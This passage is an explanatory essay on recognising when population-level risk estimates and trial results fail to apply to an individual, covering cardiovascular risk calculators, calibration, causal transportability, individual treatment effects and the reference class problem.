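# Detecting when population-level knowledge does not apply to an individual case

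## What it means for general knowledge to miss one case

Population-level knowledge is a rate, an average effect or a rule learned from many cases. Doctors use it when they tell a patient her chance of a heart attack, and language models use it when they answer a medical question from what they learned in training. It can be accurate for a population and still give the wrong answer for one person, because some fact about that person makes a generally sound rule fail. Statisticians, philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, people who test language models have studied how to spot such exceptions in time.

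Ruth, an invented patient, is 58 and lives in Leeds. Her doctor enters her age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking status and other details into QRISK3, a British calculator of heart attack and stroke risk, and gets a ten-year risk of 12%. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends offering a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) at 10% or more if lifestyle changes have not done enough, so the figure affects whether Ruth is offered one.

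According to QRISK's website, the figure is "the average risk of people with the same risk factors". So of 100 people with Ruth's entries, about 12 will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years and 88 will not. Ruth cannot tell from the figure which group she will be in, or even how the risk is spread among the 100. Perhaps each of them has a 12% chance, or perhaps 12 are certain to have an event and the other 88 are safe. If p is a person's own risk and π is the average, the variance of p is at most π(1 − π), because p lies between 0 and 1 and so p² is never larger than p. With π at 0.12, the standard deviation of individual risk could be anything from zero to about 32 percentage points. Following the 100 people for ten years would not show how the risk was spread, because about 12 events would occur either way. Some statisticians doubt that a person has a "true" risk at all, outside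 simple processes such as coin flips and the inheritance of genes.

So neither a heart attack next year nor ten healthy years would prove the 12% right or wrong. Saying that the score misses Ruth must mean something else, and it can mean at least three things.

### Three ways to miss Ruth

**The score comes from a different population.** QRISK3 draws on the records of British general practices, and its makers intend it for use in the UK, but risk scores are often used outside the populations they were built on. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, tested three scores on 79,497 adults in a Chinese community, followed for up to ten years. Among men, the number of events was 35% below the forecast of the PCE, an American score from 2013, and 29% above the forecast of PREVENT, its 2023 successor. If those average errors held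 for a man with a stated risk of 12%, the real frequency among men like him would be about 8% if the PCE had produced the score, and between 15% and 16% if PREVENT had. The errors need not hold at every level of risk, and the PCE's was largest among the people it placed at highest risk. A local score can also be wrong, since a population can change over time. China-PAR, which Chinese researchers derived from cohorts of 1998 to 2001, forecast nearly twice as many events among women as occurred.

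The direction of the error can be hard to guess. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for obstructed coronary arteries that was developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease. When other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, it overstated patients' risk, although one would expect it to understate risk there because 44% of the patients had the disease.

**The score fits Ruth's population but not her subgroup.** Suppose Ruth is a Californian of Indian descent whose risk is 12% according to PREVENT, which does not use race or ethnicity. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* groups (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked the equations on 542,848 members of a Californian health system. For Asian adults taken together, the number of cardiovascular events predicted by the fuller version of PREVENT was close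 to the number that occurred, at 96%. For South Asian adults it was 84%, so a stated 12% would correspond to roughly 14%. For Korean adults it was 107%, though that estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with no error. Pooling the groups hides some of these differences. Non-ethnic subgroups can matter too. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* found that QRISK3's figures for individual patients changed substantially once the model allowed for differences between general practices.

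**A fact that the score does not use can determine whether it applies to a patient.** Suppose that Ruth has familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited disorder that keeps cholesterol high from birth. QRISK3 has fields for her cholesterol ratio and for early heart disease in close relatives, but none for this diagnosis. NICE counts people with the disorder as high risk and tells doctors not to use a risk calculator for them. The 12% may still be a fair average for everyone with Ruth's entries, most of whom do not have the disorder. Test results can matter in a similar way. ACC (2026), the American College of Cardiology's summary of its new cholesterol guideline, recommends a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries for some patients at borderline or intermediate risk, and any calcium supports a stricter cholesterol target.

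The difference between a subgroup and a decisive fact is one of degree. People with familial hypercholesterolaemia are also a subgroup, and with enough of them one could compute a rate specific to them. But the sensible response differs. A doctor should not use the calculator for someone with this inherited disorder, whereas for people who are on HIV treatment or have recently stopped smoking, NICE warns only that the calculators may understate risk, which leaves the doctor to raise the estimate by an unstated amount.

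### Ranking people and stating their risks

A risk score can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is its ability to rank people by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a random person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a random person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies.

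The invented figures below show how the two come apart. Each patient stands for 100 people with the same entries.

| Patient | Risk according to the score | Events among 100 such people | Score divided by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 2 | 2% |
| B | 6% | 3 | 3% |
| C | 8% | 4 | 4% |
| D | 10% | 5 | 5% |
| Ruth | 12% | 6 | 6% |
| E | 16% | 8 | 8% |
| F | 20% | 10 | 10% |
| G | 24% | 12 | 12% |
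| H | 30% | 15 | 15% |
| I | 40% | 20 | 20% |

The score ranks all ten people correctly but estimates each person's risk at twice the observed frequency. At NICE's 10% threshold, seven of the ten qualify for a statin. Based on the observed frequencies, only four would, and Ruth is not one of them.

This miscalibration does not affect the AUC. Of the 1,000 people in the table, 85 had an event and 915 did not, which makes 77,775 pairs of one person with an event and one without. The person with the event has the higher score in about 69% of those pairs, counting ties as half, so the AUC is 0.69. Halving every score changes none of these comparisons, so the AUC stays the same while the calibration goes from bad to perfect. The AUC is only 0.69 even though the scores rank risk correctly, because even in the riskiest row 80 out of 100 people have no event.

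Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of two scores on two million British patients. QRISK2, the predecessor of Ruth's calculator, had an AUC of 0.771, and a version of the American Framingham score had 0.776, so Framingham ranked patients slightly better. But it overstated their risk. At the 20% threshold then in use, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for QRISK2. This kind of error is often simple to correct. When Li and colleagues adjusted the PCE to local event rates, the ratio of observed to predicted events among men rose from 0.65 to nearly 1, and the ranking barely changed.

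Calibration also comes in degrees, and Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four:

- Mean calibration requires only that the average stated risk match the overall event rate.
- Weak calibration requires also that the stated risks be neither too extreme nor too timid.
- Moderate calibration requires that, among people with a stated risk of 12%, 12 in 100 have the event.
- Strong calibration requires a match for every possible combination of entries, which they regard as utopian.

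Errors in different subgroups can cancel out, so a score can pass the weaker calibration tests and still be wrong for those subgroups. Even the last test, strong calibration, would not detect the error caused by Ruth's inherited disorder, because it covers only the score's inputs and her disorder is not one of them.

### From a study to a patient

Fuller and Flores (2015) argue in *The Risk GP Model* that standard medical prediction consists of two successive inferences, which they call generalization and particularization. Together, these turn a frequency among other people into a statement about an individual such as Ruth.

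Generalization applies a figure from a study to a target population. The Framingham researchers followed 8,491 adults for twelve years, and a doctor can use their score to estimate that women with 19 risk points have a ten-year risk of about 25%. Far more women have 19 points than the researchers observed, so the inference assumes that the people in the study resemble the target population closely enough. A large random sample from the target population would support this assumption, but clinical trials seldom sample at random, and they often exclude older patients and those with several diseases or medicines. The alternative is to know which causes matter and how common they are in both populations. According to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, whom Fuller and Flores discuss, the size of an effect will be the same in both populations if the same causal laws hold and each causally uniform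 subgroup makes up the same share. She thinks that nobody ever knows this much. Her standard is severe, since a forecast only has to be close enough to be useful, but doctors rarely state how close that is. Researchers can state more exactly when a result applies to another population by using selection diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes for the mechanisms that may differ between populations.

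Particularization is the inference from the target population to the patient. It assumes that the patient belongs to the population and that every member is equally likely to be the one whose risk the doctor is assessing. Suppose that 2 of 100 people on a list will have a heart attack. A name picked at random has a 2% chance of being one of those two. That chance rises to about 10% if one of the two is ten times as likely to be picked as anyone else on the list. The second assumption may fail in a similar way at a doctor's office, since people with vague chest symptoms are probably more likely to have their risk assessed.

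Membership can be doubtful too, above all when it depends on a diagnosis. Write O for the outcome and F for membership of the group. The doctor then needs

p(O) = p(O given F) × p(F) + p(O given not F) × p(not F).

Suppose half the members of a group have an outcome, nobody outside the group has it, and a patient has a 50% chance of being a member. Her probability of the outcome is then 25%. The standard scheme, which assumes she is a member, would give 50%.

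Even when all the assumptions hold, the 12% is only a probability given Ruth's entries. Fuller and Flores warn against confusing it with a chance determined by all the physical facts about her. If such a chance exists, it most likely differs from 12%, because the group is mixed. So when a fact about her goes unused, both inferences can be sound and their conclusion true, yet 12% can still be the wrong number to act on. Fuller and Flores advise using the narrowest informative group for which one can form a reasonable judgement. If a high-risk patient reports crushing chest pain, the relevant group is high-risk patients with crushing chest pain. Deciding which group is right in less obvious cases is the reference class problem.

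### Predicting an outcome and predicting a treatment's effect

Ruth's 12% is her predicted risk without a statin. Whether she should take one depends on how much the drug would change that risk. Fuller and Flores illustrate this change with women whose risk is 25% untreated and 20% treated. The relative risk is 20/25, or 0.8, and the risk difference is 5 percentage points. If the same relative risk applies to Ruth, a statin would lower her risk from 12% to 9.6%, a difference of 2.4 points, and about 42 women like her would have to take the drug for ten years to prevent one event on balance.

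The phrase "on balance" matters because the trial average does not show whether the drug also harmed some people. A difference of 5 points could mean that the drug spared 5 people in 100 an event and did nothing to the others, or that it spared 8 and caused an event in 3 who would otherwise have stayed well.

A good predictor of an outcome may also have no effect on it. In an example from Fuller and Flores, a patient changes the address on a health survey from her home to her workplace, which puts her in a comparison group with a different risk even though her heart has not changed.

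We can be wrong about Ruth in two separate ways. Her risk may differ from 12%, or the drug may help her more or less than it helps the average trial participant because she has an effect modifier, a characteristic that changes the size of a treatment's effect. A single fact can also change the decision without changing the forecast. For example, NICE advises against starting a statin in someone with persistent unexplained muscle pain whose creatine kinase, a marker of muscle damage, is still more than five times the normal limit on a second test. This could apply to Ruth even if her 12% risk is exactly right.

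### Being wrong and failing to notice

Two doctors might both get 12% for Ruth without knowing about her genetic disorder. One offers the statin and looks no further. The other thinks her cholesterol looks odd for someone with her habits, asks about her family and orders tests. The figure is equally unsuitable in both cases, but only the second doctor has noticed that it might be. Asking for more information, or passing the case to someone else, is deferral. If the tests confirm the disorder and the doctor sets the score aside, that is an override. The first doctor's carelessness may do Ruth little harm, since at 12% she is offered a statin anyway. If the calculator had returned 6%, she might not have been offered one.

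Riley, Collins and colleagues point out that most clinical prediction models give a single estimate of risk with no indication of its uncertainty, and they argue that models should include one. This uncertainty can be large even when a model performs well across the population. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, a study of heart risk in English primary care, showed that different modelling choices hardly changed performance across the population but greatly changed the estimated risks of individual patients.

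An error margin would help with some misses but not others. If the margin depends only on what the doctor typed in, two patients with identical entries get the same score and the same margin, even if one of them has familial hypercholesterolaemia. The warning has to come from outside the score, and at present it comes mostly from guidelines and the people at the consultation. NICE lists the groups it knows about and tells doctors not to rule out a statin just because a score is below 10% if they are concerned that it understates the risk. Fuller and Flores interpret evidence-based medicine in much the same way, with doctors told to assume by default that trial results apply and to look for evidence that the patient is an exception. This arrangement works only if doctors, or the tools they consult, can recognise an exception that nobody has listed for them.

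## When a causal finding may be carried to another population

Suppose a trial in Los Angeles finds that a drug helps patients recover, and a health official in New York wants to know how much it would help there. New York has hospital records but no trial. The two cities would almost certainly fail Nancy Cartwright's strict condition for carrying the result over. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, looked for weaker conditions. Their theory allows the two populations to differ if the analyst knows which causal mechanisms differ and has measured enough to correct for them. Because the theory deals with average effects in populations and subgroups, it can justify applying a trial result to people like Ruth, but not predicting what the drug would do to Ruth herself.

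### Graphs, interventions and selection nodes

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each node has a mechanism, a function that sets the variable's value from its direct causes and background factors outside the graph. In the Los Angeles example, let X be treatment, Y recovery and Z age. Older people seek treatment more often, so an arrow runs from Z to X. Age and treatment both affect recovery, so arrows run from Z and X to Y. A missing arrow represents the assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another.

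Pearl represents an experiment by deleting the mechanism that normally sets X, fixing X at a chosen value x and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y if everyone received x, while P(y | x) is the frequency of y among people who happened to take x. The two can differ when a factor such as age influences both who takes a drug and who recovers. A randomised trial estimates P(y | do(x)), and patient records estimate P(y | x).

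In a selection diagram, the extra nodes, labelled S, mark the differences between the source (Los Angeles) and the target (New York). An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's mechanism, or the background factors that feed into it, might differ between the two cities. Without an arrow, the analyst is assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. An analyst who attaches an S to every variable assumes that the cities share no mechanism, and the trial is then no help. The official wants to know P\*(y | do(x)), where the asterisk marks the target. This is the same as P(y | do(x), s\*), where s\* stands for "in New York".

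This effect is transportable if it can be computed uniquely from source experiments, source observations and target observations in every model that fits the selection diagram. If two models fit the diagram and agree on all of those data but imply different effects in New York, the effect is not transportable, and more data of the same kinds would not settle the question.

To show that an effect is transportable, the analyst rewrites P(y | do(x), s\*) using the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus. The rules allow the analyst to drop an observation, replace an intervention with an observation, or drop an intervention, under conditions that can be checked on the graph. The effect is transportable if the rewriting ends in an expression where S appears only in terms without a "do". The trial in Los Angeles can supply any term that has a "do" but no S, and New York's records can supply any term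 that has an S but no "do". A term with both would require an experiment in New York. For average effects, the criterion is necessary as well as sufficient, and *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds a formula whenever one exists.

### Two cities with different ages

In Pearl and Bareinboim's first example, New Yorkers are older on average and nothing else relevant differs, so S points only to age. The rewriting takes two lines:

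P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s\*) × P(z | do(x), s\*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z).

The first line splits the population by age. In the second line, S drops out of the first factor because the city affects recovery only through age, so among people of the same age it makes no difference. The "do" drops out of the second factor because a drug does not change anyone's age. This leaves the trial result for each age group in Los Angeles, weighted by the age distribution of New York.

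The formula holds for treatment and for no treatment, so it also holds for the difference between them. Suppose the drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.05 in the young and 0.20 in the old. If Los Angeles is 70% young and 30% old, the average effect there is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.095. If New York is 40% young and 60% old, its average effect is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.14. Using the Los Angeles average for New York would understate the benefit by about a third.

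The effect within each age group is directly transportable, meaning it is the same in both cities and needs no adjustment. The citywide average is transportable only after reweighting, which demographers have done for more than a century under the name of standardisation. Pearl and Bareinboim added the condition under which it is valid. The variables used for the weights must be S-admissible, meaning that no open path remains from S to the outcome once those variables are held fixed and an experiment sets the treatment. Age meets this condition here. It would not if New York also had dirtier air that slowed recovery and nobody had measured the air, because a second S would then point directly at recovery.

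Some differences between the populations can be ignored. If New Yorkers differ only in being more willing to take the drug, S points to treatment, and the difference doesn't matter because randomisation in the trial removed the influence of people's own choices. The trial is unnecessary if nothing influences both treatment and recovery in New York, because P\*(y | do(x)) then equals P\*(y | x) and the effect can be calculated from the city's own records. Pearl and Bareinboim call such an effect trivially transportable, and it remains so even if the mechanism for recovery differs between the cities.

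### The same data, different formulas

Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill affects neither treatment nor recovery, but it is a proxy for age because older people have had longer to acquire it. If 30% of young and 70% of old Los Angeles residents have strong skills, then 42 of every 100 residents do, and half of those 42 are old. The drug's average effect among them is 0.125. Among the other 58, only 9 are old, and the average effect is about 0.073.

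A survey finds strong skills in 54% of New Yorkers. There are at least two possible reasons, and they lead to different answers.

| What differs in New York | Strong skills | True average effect | Los Angeles average, unadjusted | Los Angeles effects reweighted by skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People learn the language younger, but the age mix is the same | 54% | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.101 |
| More people are old, but skill at each age is the same | 54% | 0.14 | 0.095 | 0.101 |

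If New Yorkers learn the language younger, the effect is directly transportable and the official should not adjust the figure. If New York is older, the official needs to know the ages. Reweighting by skill, the same calculation that worked for age, is wrong in both cases because it assumes that people with strong skills respond alike in both cities. In the older New York, for example, 42 of the 54 people with strong skills are old, so the effect among them is about 0.17 rather than 0.125.

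The official cannot determine from the survey which row is true. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that, more generally, any joint distribution of treatment, outcome and Z that fits the graph with language skill also fits the graph with age, although the two graphs can require different formulas. A larger sample of the same three variables would therefore not help. The two authors conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one. The practical risk seems considerable, since many entries in a medical record, such as a postcode, may be proxies of this sort.

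Their third example concerns a marker that lies on the causal path from treatment to outcome, such as cholesterol between a drug and heart disease. The source and target here can be the same city at two different times. Once a trial has shown that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers rush to sell products that lower it, and cholesterol may come to respond differently to treatment. Suppose that this response is the only mechanism that has changed and that nothing influences both who takes the drug and their cholesterol. The formula is then

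P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z | x).

The weights are now the marker's distribution among people in the target population who take the drug. Suppose 4% of treated patients with low cholesterol have a heart attack, and 12% of those with high cholesterol do. In the trial, 75% of treated patients had low cholesterol, so the overall heart attack rate was 6%. If only half of those who take the drug in the new population have low cholesterol, the rate becomes 8%. An analyst who treated cholesterol like age would use its distribution in the whole population, including people who do not take the drug. If 20% of the whole population had low cholesterol, the analyst would get 10.4%.

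The formula fails if health-conscious people are more likely both to take the drug and to eat well, because P\*(z | x) would then mix the effects of the drug and diet. Pearl and Bareinboim note that a second randomised trial could estimate the drug's effect on the marker directly, but would cost more. Such a trial could be much shorter than one that waits for heart attacks.

In larger graphs the analyst repeats these steps, and the resulting formula also shows which variables researchers don't need to measure. That may be the theory's most practical use, since they can work out the formula before they collect any data.

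### What a proof takes for granted

A transport proof shows that the formula gives the effect in the target population if the graph is right and the mechanisms without a selection node are the same in both populations. It cannot show that either condition holds. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is more demanding than knowing the causal graph of one. They also set aside measurement error, small samples and doubt about the graph.

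They argue in defence that everyone who applies a trial elsewhere makes such assumptions, usually without stating them. Researchers, they write, prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". With a selection diagram, a critic at least has something specific to dispute. A proof that no formula exists is also useful, because it shows that a bigger sample will not help and that the official needs a new measurement or a stronger assumption.

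Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, doubt that researchers often know enough to draw the diagram. They point out that entry criteria keep some patients out of a trial but do not make those who enter typical even of patients who meet the criteria. They cite the TARGET study of osteoarthritis, which had two parts with nearly identical protocols. Some centres compared the painkiller lumiracoxib with naproxen, and others compared it with ibuprofen. The patients in the two parts differed in important ways at the start, and outcomes differed between the parts even among patients who took lumiracoxib. If that can happen within one study, an analyst needs good reasons for leaving selection nodes out of a comparison between two cities. The example does not refute the theory, since reweighting can correct for measured differences, but it does make the assumption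 that nothing else differs look bold.

According to Dawid and Senn, trialists rely on a more modest assumption. To compare two formulations of a drug, they often give both to young, healthy volunteers and measure how much of the drug reaches the blood over time. The amounts would be quite different in frail, elderly patients, but trialists expect the ratio between the two formulations to be about the same, so they carry over only the ratio. They have to choose a quantity that stays the same, but they don't have to list everything that differs between volunteers and patients.

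### Which measure of effect stays the same

*Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (Cinelli and Pearl, 2020) adapts a deliberately absurd trial that the epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt used to illustrate that choice. People in Los Angeles are randomly assigned to play Russian roulette or not. Of those who play, 17.5% die, compared with 1% of those who do not. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die over the same period. The task is to predict how many people in New York would die if everyone there had to play.

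| Quantity assumed to be the same in both cities | Value in Los Angeles | Predicted deaths in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio (deaths with the game ÷ deaths without it) | 17.5 | 87.5% |
| Risk difference | 16.5 points | 21.5% |
| Survival ratio (survivors with the game ÷ survivors without it) | 5/6 | 20.8% |

The last answer is right if New Yorkers use the same six-chamber revolvers. Five in 100 would die anyway, and the game would kill one in six of the other 95. But a simple selection diagram gives no answer, because other causes of death differ between the cities and nobody can measure them all. The diagram therefore has an arrow from S to death. Huitfeldt and his co-authors responded by reasoning about the size of effects instead.

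Cinelli and Pearl replied that the diagram was too coarse. They split the causes of death into bad luck in the game and everything else, and attached S only to the latter. They also assumed that luck is independent of health and that a person dies if either cause strikes. So in both cities, the game has the same chance of killing someone who would otherwise have lived. From the trial data, that chance is (0.175 − 0.01) ÷ 0.99, or one in six, and the prediction for New York is 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/6, or 20.8%.

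The calculation also assumes that the game never saves anyone who would otherwise have died, which is obvious for Russian roulette but not for most drugs. If the analyst drops this assumption and assumes only that the game's chances of killing and of saving are the same in both cities, Cinelli and Pearl's bounds give a range of 16.8% to 20.8%.

Huitfeldt seems right that the standard diagram has no place for the fact that makes the survival ratio stable. Cinelli and Pearl also seem right that one can add this fact to a causal model, which then shows when the survival ratio will mislead, for instance if revolvers in New York have a different number of chambers. But both approaches require knowing how causes combine, and we know far more about that for revolvers than for most medicines.

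In *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) propose a rule for medicine based on a model in which biological "switches" determine whether a treatment affects a person. Under certain assumptions about how these switches are distributed, the survival ratio is stable across settings when a treatment raises a risk, and the risk ratio is stable when it lowers one. This would support multiplying Ruth's 12% risk by the statin's relative risk of 0.8, as doctors do, but not using the relative risk for side effects. Suppose a drug raises the frequency of muscle pain from 5% to 6% in a trial, and Ruth's work already gives her a 30% chance of it. Her chance on the drug would be 36% using the risk ratio, but about 31% using the survival ratio. The difference could affect whether she takes the drug. Huitfeldt and colleagues accept that their model will rarely describe reality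 perfectly, and present it as a baseline for reasoning about departures from it.

### When the graph is unknown or no formula exists

Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, combine a drug trial from one population with patient records from another, the target, without requiring the analyst to supply a causal graph. They look for a set of characteristics that accounts for the differences between the populations that matter for the outcome and also removes the confounding in the target's records, meaning the influence of anything that affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. If a set does both, people with the same characteristics should recover at the same rate whether they were assigned the drug in the trial or chose it in the target population. The same should hold for people who did not take the drug. Researchers can check this because they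 have data from both populations.

For each candidate set, the method computes how well the target's records predict the trial's results and compares this with a model that ignores the records. It starts from even odds and calculates the probability that the set meets both requirements. Lelova and colleagues also prove that if any suitable set exists, there is one within the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest group of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome, so the search can be limited to those variables.

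A match can still be a coincidence. Suppose 60% of older New Yorkers would recover if all of them took the drug. The trial in Los Angeles shows 50% because its older patients are frailer, and New York's records also show 50% because sicker people there choose the drug. The two figures agree, but both understate New York's true rate. Lelova and colleagues assume that errors do not match in this way, which seems reasonable as a rule but cannot be verified from the same data. Their method also returns no estimate when an unmeasured factor confounds the target's records, even if the trial's results would have carried over. The tests used simulated and semi-synthetic data, so they provide little evidence of how often a suitable set exists for two real hospitals.

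Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, address two situations in which analysts cannot use the original theory to estimate an effect in the target population. Either no formula for the effect exists, or one exists but nobody has collected data in the target, as when a city hospital's respiratory therapy is about to be introduced in a rural region that researchers have not yet surveyed. Their approach draws on causal abstraction, the study of when one causal model faithfully represents another. They look for a single map that turns all the source's experimental distributions into the target's, which analysts could then use to answer every causal question about the target. Such a map may not exist even when several individual effects are transportable. If no exact map exists, they use the best approximate one and convert its error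 into an interval for the effect.

The interval is certain to contain the true effect only if the target lies within a stated distance of the source. The analyst must choose that distance and still know the graph and which mechanisms may have shifted. In tests on synthetic data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value when the allowed distance was as large as the actual shift, but some were too wide to be informative. A tighter version requires the analyst to state the direction and size of the expected change beforehand. This method needs the graph but no data from the target, so it relaxes a different requirement from Lelova and colleagues' method.

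### From an average effect to one patient

Even a perfect transport formula gives only an average effect, which may differ from the effect on an individual. For example, the drug raised older patients' chance of recovery by 0.20, which could mean that 50% of them recover with treatment and 30% without it. Both columns below fit these rates exactly.

| Older patients, out of 100 | Fewest helped | Most helped |
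|---|---|---|
| Recover only if treated | 20 | 50 |
| Recover only if untreated | 0 | 30 |
| Recover either way | 30 | 0 |
| Do not recover either way | 50 | 20 |

The drug could therefore benefit anywhere from 20% to 50% of patients and harm anywhere from zero to 30%. In general, if a fraction p recover with treatment and q without it, the share who benefit lies between the larger of 0 and p − q and the smaller of p and 1 − q. A bigger trial would not narrow this range, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

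Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that these shares should affect treatment decisions, and that records of what patients choose can help estimate them. In their invented example, a trial of a drug for a deadly disease finds that 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, among both men and women. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. The survival rate among these men is 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't. Among the women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

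Of 100 men, 70 choose the drug, and 49 of them survive. The trial shows that only 49 would survive if all 100 took it, so none of the 30 who avoid the drug could have survived on it. But 21 of those 30 survive without it, so the drug would have killed them. The trial also shows that only 21 of the 100 would survive if nobody took the drug. The 21 survivors who avoid it already make up that number, so the 49 survivors who take it would have died without it. Men therefore have a 49% chance of benefit and a 21% chance of harm. The same reasoning gives women a 28% chance of benefit and no chance of harm. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has a real decision to make.

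Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". If a doctor knows only a man's sex, the man's chance of survival is 49% with treatment and 21% without. Suppose the doctor took "first, do no harm" to mean that the chance of benefit must be more than three times the chance of harm. The man would go untreated, since 49 is less than 63 (three times 21), and in a large group of such men 28 more in every 100 would die. Mueller and Pearl do not propose this threshold for these figures, but any rule that departs from the average effect leads to extra deaths in the same way. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make the general point in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* that when the outcome is death, policies that weigh what would have happened otherwise will usually lead to more deaths.

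Another objection is philosophical. Dawid and Senn doubt that there is any fact about what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment, unless the world is fully deterministic. On that view, the groups in the table of older patients may not exist.

Researchers also disagree about whether it is coherent to give extra weight to harm. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, consider a choice between a revolver that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, and a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts half as much as a life saved by choosing the deadlier one, the calculation favours the deadlier gun. They suggest treating each person's outcome as random, so that the decision depends on probabilities of survival.

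Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can support a sensible preference in another setting, where a judge can release defendants or set cash bail. Bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the defendants for whom bail causes an arrest, even though bail slightly lowers the number of arrests overall. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they are defined over what would happen under every option, not only over what does happen.

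The proof answers the charge of incoherence, but it does not make it easier to find the shares of people helped and harmed. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that data can determine the expected value of a decision only for preferences that depend on the outcome rates under each option separately. Mueller and Pearl obtained exactly 49% and 21% by choosing figures so that the bounds would meet. Using the same trial with different records, Dawid and Senn can only place the chance of benefit between 28% and 40%. The method also requires the people in the trial and in the records to be alike, which Dawid and Senn consider even less plausible than the usual assumption that trial patients resemble the patient in question.

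The two sides disagree less about the example than their language suggests. Mueller and Pearl say that a marker for the men whom the drug would kill could raise survival to 70%. Dawid and Senn say that it is better to observe a relevant fact about the patient than to calculate with an unobserved one. Here the doctor can easily obtain such a fact, because every man whom the drug would kill would choose not to take it. If the doctor asks each man what he wants and follows his answer, 49 of the 70 who want the drug survive, as do 21 of the 30 who do not. In total, 70 of the 100 survive, compared with 49 if the doctor treats them all.

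## Choosing a comparison group for one person

A reference class is the group whose observed frequency serves as one person's probability. Fuller and Flores advise doctors to use the narrowest informative reference class for which they can form a reasonable judgement. Often several groups qualify, and their rates differ. Ruth's age, her blood pressure and her family history each put her in a group with its own rate of heart attacks, as does any combination of them. Nobody has a general way to choose among these groups, which is known as the reference class problem.

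Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, say the problem occurs when a person belongs to two classes with different frequencies of an outcome, and neither class lies inside the other. The English logician John Venn described the problem in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave it its standard form in 1949.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates two questions. The metaphysical question is whether Ruth has a single probability of having a heart attack, given that the number changes with the description of her. The epistemological question is which of the available numbers she and her doctor should rely on. Hájek thinks the metaphysical question goes away if we treat conditional probability as basic. Ruth has one probability given that she is a woman of 58 and another given that she has high cholesterol, and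 these conflict no more than a town's distances from London and York do. But she still needs to know which condition to use when deciding about the statin.

Philosophers usually treat the choice of comparison group as a problem for frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that offers real guidance. The classical interpretation, for example, calculates probabilities by counting equally likely cases. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, points out that two tossed coins can be described by three cases (no heads, one head, two heads) or by four, if the order matters. The chance of two heads is then 1/3 or 1/4, and the theory has no rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

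Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can avoid the reference class problem if they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. But that permits almost any belief. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow and 1% sure that it will not. This person has no reference class problem, but is no use as an adviser. If we also require beliefs to match known frequencies, we have to choose which frequencies, which is the reference class problem again.

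### Alfred at the rodeo

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo at which many spectators had not paid. Roth and Tolbert use a later version by Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in which 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Ten of the 1,000 were scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout present. The probability that he paid is 1% if we class him with all the spectators, 90% with the scouts and 67% with the Canadians.

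Taken literally, the figures imply that Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make 11, but only 10 people paid, so at least one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both. We can easily fix the example by supposing instead that the figures are rates from many earlier rodeos, none of which had a Canadian scout in the crowd.

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The narrowest class here is Canadian scouts, but there are no statistics for them. The next candidates are scouts and Canadians, and neither is narrower because neither contains the other. Reliability might decide between them. If the Canadian rate came from only three people, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 99%, and it would be reasonable to ignore that rate and use the scouts' 90%. But with records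 of a million scouts and a million Canadians, both rates would be reliable and they would still differ.

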